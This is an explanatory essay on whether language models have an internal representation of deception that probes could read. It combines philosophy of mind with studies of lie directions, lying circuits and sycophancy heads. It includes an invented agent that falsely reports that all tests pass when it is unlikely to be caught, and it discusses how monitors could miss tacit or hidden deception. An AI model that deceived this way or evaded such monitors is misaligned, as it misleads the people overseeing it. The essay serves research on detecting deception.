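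Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network that doesn't seem to fit this picture. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which it had not seen in training. Network B learned the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its connection strengths differed from A's throughout the network, and no part of B stood for the extra sentence. If each belief were a separate item, B should have been A with one item added. Since every answer used many of the same connections, Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which stored belief had caused it.

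One reply is that the separate items exist but are hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could delete that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues admit that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one. Probing can be seen as a search for such codes. If a direction tracked one proposition, and removing that direction changed only the behaviour that depended on the proposition, it would be a good candidate.

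Another reply is that a belief is a pattern of activity. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) over Network A's four hidden units, and other sentences produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues object that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. Critics then propose that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but answer that the same connections underlie all of them, so one can't be active while another is idle, whereas one of Clouseau's beliefs can be active while another is idle.

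Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, questions the inference that a belief cannot cause an action if it has no separate part of the network to itself. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the gene's chemical structure may not be a natural unit in biochemistry. A belief could likewise cause an action even if the states that realise it look arbitrary in a description of the network. Egan also cites Forster and Saidel's simple distributed network, in which a single representation can be added or deleted by itself. A distributed code therefore need not prevent Henry from forgetting only the car keys.

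Other philosophers give up the assumption that beliefs are inner causes. According to Egan, Dennett and Van Gelder hold that a belief is a pattern in what someone does. If so, no discovery about wiring could show that beliefs don't exist, and a model's belief, or its aim to deceive, could be tacit.

Ramsey and colleagues require more of a belief than a monitor needs. Activity patterns are short-lived, but a monitor needs a pattern only while the model is answering. Ramsey and colleagues' question about Clouseau is a bigger problem for a monitor. When the bakery model denies knowing its user's gender, a probe may find both a belief that the user is a woman and a tendency to refuse personal questions. Only intervening on each could show which one produced the denial.

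### A worked example with four units

Suppose a model represents two facts about a sentence. Let a be +1 if the model believes the sentence and −1 if it disbelieves it, and let b be +1 if the model asserts the sentence and −1 if it denies it. Four units carry both facts:

h = a·u + b·v, with u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and v = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

The model is lying when a and b differ, which is when their product a·b is −1.

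| a (belief) | b (assertion) | Activations h | Score with w = u | a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −1, 0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 0, −1, 0) | −1 | +1 |

No single unit reveals the belief in every case. The first unit is 0 in both middle rows, although the model believes the sentence in one and disbelieves it in the other. A researcher who examined units one at a time might conclude that the network has no clear representation of belief. But a linear probe with w = u recovers it exactly:

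w·h = a(u·u) + b(u·v) = a·1 + b·0 = a

The same probe still gives the correct sign of a if the first unit is stuck at 0. It then returns (3a − b)/4, which is 0.5 or 1 when a is +1 and −0.5 or −1 when a is −1.

A local code for the same facts would be h = (a, b, 0, 0), with one unit for belief and one for assertion. Because u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the distributed code is a rotated version of this one. A linear probe can weight the units in any combination, so the rotation doesn't change what the probe can separate. Grant and colleagues found a running count in recurrent networks that was also spread over many units and still easy to isolate after a suitable rotation.

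A linear probe cannot detect the lie itself from a representation that encodes only belief and assertion. The two honest rows of the table are opposites, and so are the two lying rows, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 if the four cases are equally common. The same is true for the local code (a, b, 0, 0), so concentrating each fact in one unit would not help.

Hinton and colleagues describe the same obstacle in a toy language where "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Neither the first letter nor the second is enough by itself to tell whether a string is a word, and no weighted sum of single letters can separate the words from the non-words. Adding units that detect the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem. These units respond to combinations of letters, but the network doesn't need a separate unit for every word.

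A transformer's MLP can compute the missing combination in the four-unit example too. If h₁ and h₂ are the first two units, then

|h₁| − |h₂| = a·b

For example, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 in the first row and 0 − 1 = −1 in the second. The MLP could add the result to the residual stream along a new direction, t = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which is perpendicular to both u and v. A probe with w = t would then detect every lie.

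A nonlinear probe could instead apply this formula to the original activations. It would catch every lie before the model had compared its belief with its assertion, which might be very useful to a monitor. But its success wouldn't show that the model represents its answer as a lie, because the probe itself would have done the comparison.

### More features than units

A layer of four units has room for only four perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to represent many more features than it has units in a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which each feature has its own direction but the directions overlap slightly, so more of them fit.

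The overlap causes interference. Suppose the four-unit model also represents a fifth feature, of strength c, along the first unit alone. That direction overlaps with u, since (1, 0, 0, 0)·u = 1/2, and the belief probe now returns

w·h = a + c/2

When c is 1, the score still has the right sign. When c is 3 and the model disbelieves the sentence, the score is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the probe wrongly indicates that the model believes it. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller, and interference is rare if few features are active at once. Hinton and colleagues similarly said that their distributed codes work well only when few features are present together. A deception probe could therefore give false alarms on unusual texts that strongly activate many features, even if its direction is correct.

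Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property in the world that the direction represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The dispute over local and distributed codes is about vehicles. Even when a probe finds a real vehicle, researchers can be wrong about its content, as when a direction they take to represent truth actually tracks obedience.

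The linear representation hypothesis concerns the form in which models represent features. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that models represent many features as directions, so a weighted sum of activations can recover them. The strong form extends this to all features. Linear probes succeed on many properties, which supports the weak form, but deception could still be an exception.

The four-unit example illustrates a possible exception. The size of the first unit's activation is 1 for honest answers and 0 for lies, while its sign depends on the sentence. If later layers used the size and ignored the sign, the model would have a working variable for honesty that no linear probe could read. The strong hypothesis rules this out, but it leaves open whether a model has a variable for deception at all.

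### Removing one deception direction after another

If models do represent deception as a direction, they may use more than one. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models write persuasive arguments for either the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They tested four Qwen models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek reasoning models. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activations to separate the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was below 70% for the smallest models, about 80% for the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and about 90% for the larger DeepSeek model. The classifiers worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

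Next, the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the activations, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This method, iterative nullspace projection, uses the same erasure formula in each round as amnesic probing. They report about 20 deception-related directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the larger DeepSeek model and the largest Qwen model.

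The number of rounds depends on how the noise is arranged as well as on how many signals there are, so these figures don't mean that a model contains 100 separate copies of a deception signal. The average deceptive activation minus the average honest one is a single vector. Removing it would make the two averages equal, and no linear score could then differ on average between the groups. The researchers instead removed the classifier's w, which usually points in a somewhat different direction because the regression relies less on noisy parts of the activations. Suppose a model represents "this is false" clearly along one direction and noisily along another. The first classifier relies mostly on the clear copy, so removing its w leaves most of the noisy copy for the next round. If both copies were equally noisy, the classifier would weight them equally and removing w once would erase both.

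The result could mean that larger models encode deception redundantly. That would help monitoring, because a probe that could no longer use one direction could use another.

The directions may instead track different things that happened to accompany wrong answers in this dataset. An argument for a false claim may be vaguer, cite weaker evidence or contain more invented detail than an argument for a true one. A classifier could detect any of these differences even if the model had no representation of deception. Boxo and colleagues repeated the removal partly to check that their classifiers were not just using correlated features, but a large set of correlated features would produce the same slow decline. They also acknowledge that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not elicit true deception.

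Testing the directions on a different kind of lie would help decide between these readings. The directions should all keep working if they are redundant copies of one deception signal, but most should fail if they are features specific to these arguments. Boxo and colleagues report no such test. Other probes have often failed to transfer between kinds of deception, so most of the directions are more likely to be a collection of correlates, though a few could still carry a common signal.

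## Deception without an internal variable that stands for it

Searching for deception directions can produce a general detector only if different lies share a signal, and they may not. A model could reliably deceive people even if nothing inside it represents deception. We would then have no particular reason to expect a probe trained on some of its lies to detect the others. The argument that this could happen comes from a dispute in the philosophy of mind about how people think.

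### Knowledge built into a system

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption that a system can know something only if some part of it stands for what it knows. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, expressed a similar assumption in the slogan "no computation without representation".

Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representations. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but not the rules of arithmetic. Its engineers arranged the circuits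 to produce the right answers. A calculator that looked up "2 + 2 = 4" in a stored table would represent that fact explicitly.

Fodor's position was narrower than the slogan suggests. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes a later version, "No intentional causation without explicit representation", and explains that it covers only thoughts that are occurring now and causing something. Fodor held that a thought has effects through its form, so a thought with no form of its own in the system could not cause behaviour. If Fodor is right, an intention that produces a lie must be explicitly present while it does so, and a detector might be able to find it.

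But Fodor did not require the rules of thought to be explicit, because some must be built in to avoid a regress. If a system had to consult a stored rule before every step, it would need another rule for applying the first one, and another for applying that.

The same regress arises if we say that a model understands something by activating a feature for it. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by studying a mental picture of the board. Something must still choose a move on the pictured board, which is the original problem again. Likewise, if a model tracks its own lies with a "lie" feature, something must work out when to activate the feature and how to respond to it. The explanation has to end in circuits that do this without a further representation of what they are doing.

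The regress argument shows that some of a model's abilities must be tacit, but not that deception is one of them. It does count against the proposal to make models safe by listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. Even a complete list could omit something the model does through the way its circuits act on those features.

### The program that brings its queen out early

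Dennett also described a chess programmer who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where such a tendency could come from, and what a probe could read depends on the answer.

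The program might construct the goal while running. It could have a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the program forms the goal "deploy the queen", even though the rule doesn't mention queens. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, but it is the best case for a monitor because a probe reads what a model computes as it runs. A language model with no standing aim to deceive could still form an explicit one when the situation called for it.

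The tendency might instead come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the weakest and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make early on, the program will turn to the queen too soon. It has in effect judged every other move too timid, but it never recorded that judgement. An AI agent might similarly start reassuring its user only after running out of ways to do the task. A probe that could identify which step the agent had reached would then detect the failure, provided that the agent couldn't also reach that step while behaving honestly.

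The program's opponents may also be responsible for drawing out its queen. If its opening tactics are poor, good players will keep forcing it to use its queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions made up only of left and right turns, which lead to a particular house that nobody could locate without following them or tracing them on a map. A model that agrees with whatever its users suggest could similarly confirm many falsehoods if they ask leading questions, and studying the model alone would not reveal which ones. But this is a doubtful case of strategic deception, because nothing in the model is directed at producing the false beliefs. In the chess case, Cummins attributes the goal of drawing out the queen to the opponent.

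Finally, the program might execute the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled. Cummins denies that such a program *believes* it should deploy the queen, because it can't use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or revise it in the light of evidence. Spitzer would count the built-in rule as a tacit representation, since the machinery's function is to carry information about what to do. They disagree about what to call a representation, but on either view the program never consults the rule. It does represent that the game is at an early stage, however, so a probe could detect what triggers the behaviour. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe may have worked this way.

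A tacit rule or goal can therefore leave readable traces. But these traces depend on how the behaviour arises, and deception may arise in several ways in the same model, which makes it difficult to monitor.

### A decision without stored reasons

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a stronger example. It combines a neural network that rates positions with a search through possible continuations. The network's rating reflects some of the program's information about a position. But the program may choose move A over move B only because the many continuations it examined after A turned out better on average. In that case, the reason A is better is spread over the whole search, and there may be no single part of the program from which anyone could read it.

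Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks even if the program had no feature for them and found each one through a separate search.

The decision must be explicit at some point, because something has to determine that the program plays A. A probe could read that choice, but anyone watching the board could see it a moment later. A deceptive model's choice of words is just as easy to observe, but a monitor needs to know why the model chose them.

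An invented example shows how a search could produce lies. An agent reports on software tests to a user, who then releases the software or rejects it. The agent values a release at +1 and a rejection at −1, and it predicts the result of each report it could make. Admitting that two tests fail is always worth 0.2, because the user then releases the software 60% of the time and rejects it the other 40%.

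| Situation | Value of reporting "all tests pass" | Value of reporting "two tests fail" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests fail; the user checks the log 10% of the time and rejects the software | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 | Lies |
| Two tests fail; the user checks the log 50% of the time and rejects the software | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.2 | Tells the truth |
| All tests pass; the user rejects the software 10% of the time for other reasons | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 | Tells the truth |

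The agent lies when it is likely to get away with it and is honest when it is likely to be caught. This adaptation to the user distinguishes strategic deception from a reflex. The agent has an explicit goal and explicit information about the tests, but it has no variable that marks a report as deceptive, and it never needs one. The two values it compares are 0.8 and 0.2 in both the first row, where it lies, and the last row, where it is honest, so a probe that read only those values could not distinguish the two cases.

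A probe that read the agent's search might do better. When the agent considers lying, it examines a future in which the user finds the failed tests in the log, and that future doesn't arise when the tests pass. A feature for "the user finds out" could therefore indicate deception in this example. A probe for that feature would miss a lie that the agent thought nobody could check, and it might give a false alarm when the agent was planning a surprise party. A monitor could also compare the test results with the report directly, but someone would have to specify in advance which facts to compare.

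Smith and colleagues use tree search to show that a system can behave in a regular way without a shared internal cause. They don't think current language models are likely to work by tree search, but they suggest that models which reason in activations instead of words might be somewhat similar.

### From an intention to a mechanism

Interpretability researchers often hope that each description of a model as an agent with beliefs and aims, such as "the model intends to deceive the user", will match a single description of its internals, such as "this direction is active at layer 40". For deception, this would mean a feature that is active whenever the model deceives, which Smith and colleagues call the easiest possible case. They doubt that simpler, reflex-like deception works this way, and expect each kind to have its own mechanism.

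An intention could instead be a combination of simpler states. To deceive someone deliberately, a model needs some grasp of the facts, an estimate of what the other person believes and a prediction of how a statement will change that belief. Each of these might have a variable that a probe can read, even if the combination has none. A monitor could watch for the parts, but they also occur without deception, since an honest teacher estimates what a student believes and predicts how an explanation will change it. The monitor would have to check how the parts relate, such as whether the predicted belief contradicts the facts.

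A model might also have several mechanisms that do the same job, perhaps one for each way of phrasing a question. Each could have a clear internal variable, but a probe trained on one mechanism would miss the others. A developer with labelled examples of each mechanism could train separate probes for them.

The most difficult possibility is that deception emerges from many simple operations and has no compact description in terms of them. The usual illustration is the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Gliders appear nowhere in the rules, and no cell stands for one. Looking for the part of the system that represents the glider would be a mistake like that of the visitor in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*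 who has seen the colleges and libraries and asks where the university is.

Gliders are nevertheless easy to detect, because they take only a few forms and a program can scan the grid for those shapes. So emergence alone doesn't prevent a probe from detecting deception. A probe fails if the deception takes a different form each time, or if its form is too complicated to learn from the available examples.

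Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the lies have no common form for a classifier to learn. Suppose a program stores a model's answer to every possible input in a table. It finds each answer by converting the input into a hash, a scrambled code that gives the answer's location in the table. The program would tell the same lies as the model. But a classifier trained on the codes for some of the lies could not predict the others, because the codes follow no pattern related to honesty. A monitor could catch such a lie only in other ways, such as by comparing the program's answer with the correct one.

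The table stores each answer explicitly, as Spitzer's table-based calculator does, but nothing in it stands for deception. A system can therefore represent some things explicitly but not others. Nobody could build the full table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model has to compress what it learns, which favours reusing mechanisms across situations. It could still memorise some responses, and it might use different mechanisms for different kinds of deception.

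### Reasons to expect a readable signal anyway

Language models have simple variables for some of the states that people attribute to them. In many chat models, removing a single direction from the activations largely stops them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also change the model's stated preferences. These findings are strong evidence that descriptions of a model as an agent sometimes match something simple inside it. Deception could also have a simple variable.

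Refusal may be especially likely to have its own internal variable, though. Developers train models to refuse, and every refusal has much the same result, so a single variable is an efficient way to produce it. That variable also represents a decision, and even the chess program has to represent its decisions explicitly. Lies, by contrast, have no typical wording, and a statement is a lie because of how it relates to the speaker's beliefs. The refusal direction shows that such variables can exist, but not that every state that matters to safety has one.

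A detector can look up what the model takes to be true and compare it with what the model says, which avoids having to look for an intention. This seems most promising for fixed facts, such as which country Paris is in. It is harder for claims like "this safeguard is adequate" or "I can find no security flaw in this program", which the model must work out as it goes, so there may be no stored belief to compare with the claim. The model may also say whatever the user wants to hear without working out whether it is true. That can mislead the user as badly as a lie, but there is no contrary belief for a detector to find.

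Probes can be useful without catching every kind of deception. Finding a mechanism for one kind helps even if other kinds have none, and narrowing the search to half of a network is better than having to treat the whole network as the mechanism. But incomplete coverage changes what a low score means. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a transcript contains deception, and the probe flags 1% of honest transcripts. If the probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts, one that it passes has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. If half of all deception lacks the signal and the probe catches only 45%, the chance is about 6%. The auditor needs to know which figure applies, but tests that include only deception with the signal would suggest 1% in both cases.

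Supporters of probes can also say that a classifier needs only a reliable correlate of deception, so it doesn't have to settle philosophical questions about intention. This is a good answer to the claim that researchers must explain deception before they can detect any of it. But somebody still has to decide which examples to label as deceptive, which is difficult. And if different kinds of deception have no common cause, there is less reason to expect a correlate that works for some kinds to work for a new one. In some tests, probes trained on one kind of lie failed on another, as one would expect without a common cause, although a badly chosen direction could also explain many of these failures.

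Smith and colleagues wrote that the models of 2025 reliably disclosed strategic deception in their written reasoning and struggled to carry out complicated plans without that reasoning. The written plan then serves as the shared mechanism. Even if the deception had no variable of its own in the activations at first, writing the plan down would give it an explicit form. People can look for it in the text, or use a probe to look for it in the activations, since later tokens draw on the plan.

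The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because researchers recognise strategic deception mainly by reading the plan and could have missed cases where the model never wrote one down. Smith and colleagues also expect the dependence on written reasoning to weaken if models can do more in a single forward pass, hide their reasoning in a code or reason without words. When a model does write down its plan, a monitor that reads the text may catch the deception without a probe. The argument about tacit deception concerns cases where there is no written plan.

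### Telling a tacit goal from a missed variable

A failed search doesn't show that a variable is missing, because researchers may have looked for the wrong one. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. Probes for the state of the board gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the current player or the opponent.

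A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. As with belief and assertion in the four-unit example, linear probes could recover each fact perfectly and still do no better than chance on colour. A researcher who tested only for colour could wrongly conclude that the network had no explicit record of the board. Similarly, a model might have no direction for "I am deceiving" but a clear one for "the user doesn't know this yet" or "this answer keeps the story consistent".

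Behaviour can help show what a model believes and wants without relying on a particular internal variable. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose. A defence lawyer preparing a case, for example, may accept that the client is innocent, whether or not they believe it. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying the situation, because belief should respond to evidence, whereas acceptance also changes with what is at stake. A model that denied having a hidden goal might likewise be accepting the denial as part of its task. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal tools with tests of behaviour across many settings. A well-designed dataset might also allow a probe to distinguish the two, but they note that designing one would be a research project in itself.

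Such tests could show that a model deceives strategically, but not that its deception is tacit. If changing one internal variable turned deception on and off across unrelated tasks and left the model's knowledge and other abilities intact, that would be strong evidence of an explicit representation. If every effective intervention worked on only one kind of deception, or also damaged honest uses of the same ability, deception would look more like a combination of parts. Even then, a better choice of variable might reveal an explicit representation.

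The best evidence that deception was tacit would be an explanation of how the model deceives without a variable for deception, detailed enough to predict when it will deceive. The study of small counting transformers came close to this standard for a different property, the number of responses left. For the simplest model, one could prove from the attention equation that this number was missing from the activations, rather than infer it from a probe's failure.

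Some simple systems also pursue a goal with no variable for it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of control that each responded directly to the world. Spitzer quotes Brooks's conclusion that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world or of the system's intentions. Female crickets find mates in a similar way. The cricket's breathing tube is tuned to the song of males of her own species, and each burst of song makes her turn and move towards it. Because the song keeps repeating, she can correct her course and reach the male without a map or a plan. In both cases, the claim that there is no goal variable rests on knowing how the mechanism works.

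The robots and crickets don't deceive anyone, and they are much simpler than a language model, but researchers could build comparable test cases for deception. They could write some small programs like the software-testing agent, which lies without marking its reports as lies, and others that behave identically but set a "deceive" variable and then act on it. They could convert both kinds into networks and give them to people who search for deception variables, without revealing which is which. If a search method couldn't tell the two kinds apart, its failure to find a deception variable in a large model would be poor evidence that the model had none.

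## Where and when models compute a lie

Researchers have begun to trace how real language models produce lies. Some switch off individual components to see which ones a false answer depends on. Others search a model's written reasoning for the sentence after which the model becomes likely to deceive. Both kinds of experiment help show which layers and token positions contain information that a probe could read.

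### Assembling a false answer

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B factual questions with an instruction to lie, such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The model is small, with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each. To produce a relevant lie, it has to combine the instruction with the subject of the question, here Australia.

The chat software inserts a few template tokens between the question and the answer to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These tokens are the same in every conversation, but a transformer runs all its layers at every position, so it can use these positions to work on the answer.

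Huan and colleagues examined this computation with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer and shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In one run, the late layers at the question mark predicted "Canberra", the true answer. At one of the template tokens, they gave some weight to "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the last template token the model predicted "Melbourne". At the earlier positions, the final layer replaced the answer with the next template token. The model also rehearsed its answers like this when it answered honestly, so rehearsal isn't a sign of lying.

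The researchers disabled parts of the model to find out what the lie depends on, and scored how convincing its lies still were, averaging across 200 prompts. Blocking the template tokens' attention to the subject weakened the lies most around layer 10. Blocking their attention to words such as "lie" and "deceive" weakened the lies most around layers 11 and 12. Disabling attention at the last position before the answer had its main effect around layer 13. Information about the subject seems to reach the template tokens first, followed by information about the instruction, and the result then moves to the last position.

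The test of that last step was crude because it removed all the information the last position received at a given layer, whatever its source. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers blocked only the last position's attention to the template tokens and found a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

Disabling the MLPs at the template tokens in layers 1 to 15 also weakened the lies, and the model often told the truth instead. The effect was largest around layer 2, well before the template tokens attend to the subject or the instruction, so the MLPs in those early layers can't be combining the two. They may instead prepare the template tokens to attend to both later.

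Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced the share of false answers from above 90% to the level seen when the model tries to answer honestly, which was below 10% on these questions. The researchers chose the heads one at a time, starting with the one whose loss reduced lying most, then adding the one that reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. In an example with a longer answer, the model had described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it described him as the founder of Amazon. These heads may not contain the lie itself. If they only pass on the instruction to lie, switching them off would also make the model answer as if it had never been given that instruction.

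Disabling the same MLPs and attention at the template tokens made little difference when the model answered honestly. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But their honest prompts contain no instruction that changes the answer, so the model has less to combine. A fairer comparison would use a task where the model must work out one answer and then truthfully give a different one.

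The scratchpad stores information, since one position computes a result and another uses it. But the two positions are only a few tokens apart, and a one-word answer needs the result only once. The cached entries remain available afterwards, so a model writing a longer lie might keep using them, or it might base each new sentence on the original instruction or on the false sentences already written. Swapping the template tokens' activations partway through a long answer, as in the substitution test on counting models, could help distinguish these possibilities.

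The layer a probe reads also matters. In an example that Huan and colleagues plotted, a direction separating lying from honest prompts showed little activity before layer 10, varied widely from layer 10 to 15, and was steadily active after that. Pushing the activations in layers 10 to 15 along this direction towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, although the model was still prompted to lie.

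### The same pattern without a lie

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, ran something like the fairer comparison, mainly on the same Llama model. They showed it true and false statements, under a prompt to be honest and under a prompt to lie. At every layer, they found a true–false direction for each prompt by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, then compared the two directions by cosine similarity.

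Once the model had separated true from false statements, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they moved apart, and in later layers they were almost opposite. The pattern was robust across 156 wordings of the instruction.

The directions also separated in this way when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. They did not separate when the model made honest mistakes. The viewpoint task involves no deception, so the pattern seems to appear whenever a model works out one answer and gives a transformed version of it.

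Yang and colleagues call this rotation, but two fixed directions could produce it without anything turning. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the model is about to answer "true" and −1 if it is about to answer "false". Suppose the activations carry t along a direction u with strength p, and a along a perpendicular direction v with strength q:

h = p·t·u + q·a·v

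If u and v have length 1, the true–false difference is 2(pu + qv) for honest answers, where a equals t, and 2(pu − qv) for lies, where a is the opposite of t. The cosine between these two is

(p² − q²) / (p² + q²)

Early on, the model has worked out the truth but not its answer, so q is near zero and the cosine is near 1. When the truth and the answer are equally strong, the cosine is 0. When the answer is three times as strong as the truth, the cosine is −0.8, but a probe can still read the truth along u. This would explain why some of Jayabahu's probes for the true bit worked at early layers and reversed at later ones, while probes fitted on both honest and deceptive trials kept working.

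Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with the average outputs from lying runs. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the model's answers, and replacing their outputs also rotated the true–false direction. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but they don't claim that one produces the other.

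They also trained a classifier on the path that each run's activations took across the layers. It distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy (guessing would give 33%), and with 77% accuracy on instructions it hadn't seen. In another test, the model played roles such as a salesperson on commission without being told to lie. A classifier trained on instructed lies reached 68% accuracy in that setting, and one trained on the role-play reached 76% on instructed lies. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the prompt, since a direction the classifier used grouped failed attempts to lie with successful ones.

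### Attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, resembles lying if the model detects the mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do detect it, based on experiments on twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

In the sycophancy task, a user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the other main task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey scored every attention head by how much its output changed between wrong and correct claims:

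score = ‖average output for wrong claims − average output for correct claims‖

For each task, Pandey selected the √N highest-scoring heads (rounded up) in a model with N heads. Two random selections of that size would share about one head. The actual selections shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

In the second task, which Pandey calls "factual lying", the model only judges a statement in the prompt and does not lie itself. For comparison with actual lying, Pandey also told seven models to assert a false answer. The table includes four of them.

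| Model | Heads selected per task | Shared by sycophancy and true-or-false judgement | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

The overlap with instructed lying is usually smaller, though still far above chance. It is also harder to interpret, because the lying prompts include the false answer and the honest prompts include no answer. Some heads may have responded to that difference.

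The heads also seem connected in similar ways across tasks. Pandey used path patching, which measures how much of one head's influence passes through a particular later head or directly to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects for sycophancy and true-or-false judgement had a correlation of 0.993, and in Phi-4 the correlations among the three tasks were at least 0.988.

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The nearly unchanged accuracy also means that these heads can't be the only place where the model detects false statements. Their role also differs between models, since silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

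No small set of heads seemed necessary in the largest models. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, sycophancy rose by 3.5 points, no more than replacing random heads could produce. Pandey suggests that other heads did the same job. The equivalent test on Llama-3.3-70B raised sycophancy by only 3 points, which Pandey attributes to that model's low starting rate of 3.5%. This explanation is weak because erasing the sycophancy direction from the same model's residual stream raised the rate by 27 points.

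The evidence on timing is less clear. Pandey used the logit lens to compare runs where the model gave in to the user with runs where it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups peaked before the final layer, at 127% and 89% above its final value, respectively. In Llama-3.1-70B, it peaked at the final layer. Pandey takes the earlier peak as a sign that small models compute the right answer and then override it. But if a model detected the error equally well in both groups and overrode the right answer in only one, the gap should start small and grow towards the end.

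Training against sycophancy seems to leave the signal in place. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 cut the 70B model's sycophancy rate from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, which lowered its sycophancy rate from 28% to 2%. A probe fitted on sycophancy prompts ranked false statements above true ones with an AUROC of about 0.84 both before and after this training. Similar probes scored 0.83 and 0.85 on two other models but only 0.61 on the smallest model.

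These results are evidence of a common signal for "this claim is false", which is different from a common signal for deception. An honest assistant that corrects its user would also have the falsehood signal.

Shared heads don't guarantee that a probe will transfer. When a user asked the model to agree with an opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were among the most active. But the direction they wrote was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, so a probe trained on factual errors would miss this kind of agreement.

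### The sentence after which deception becomes likely

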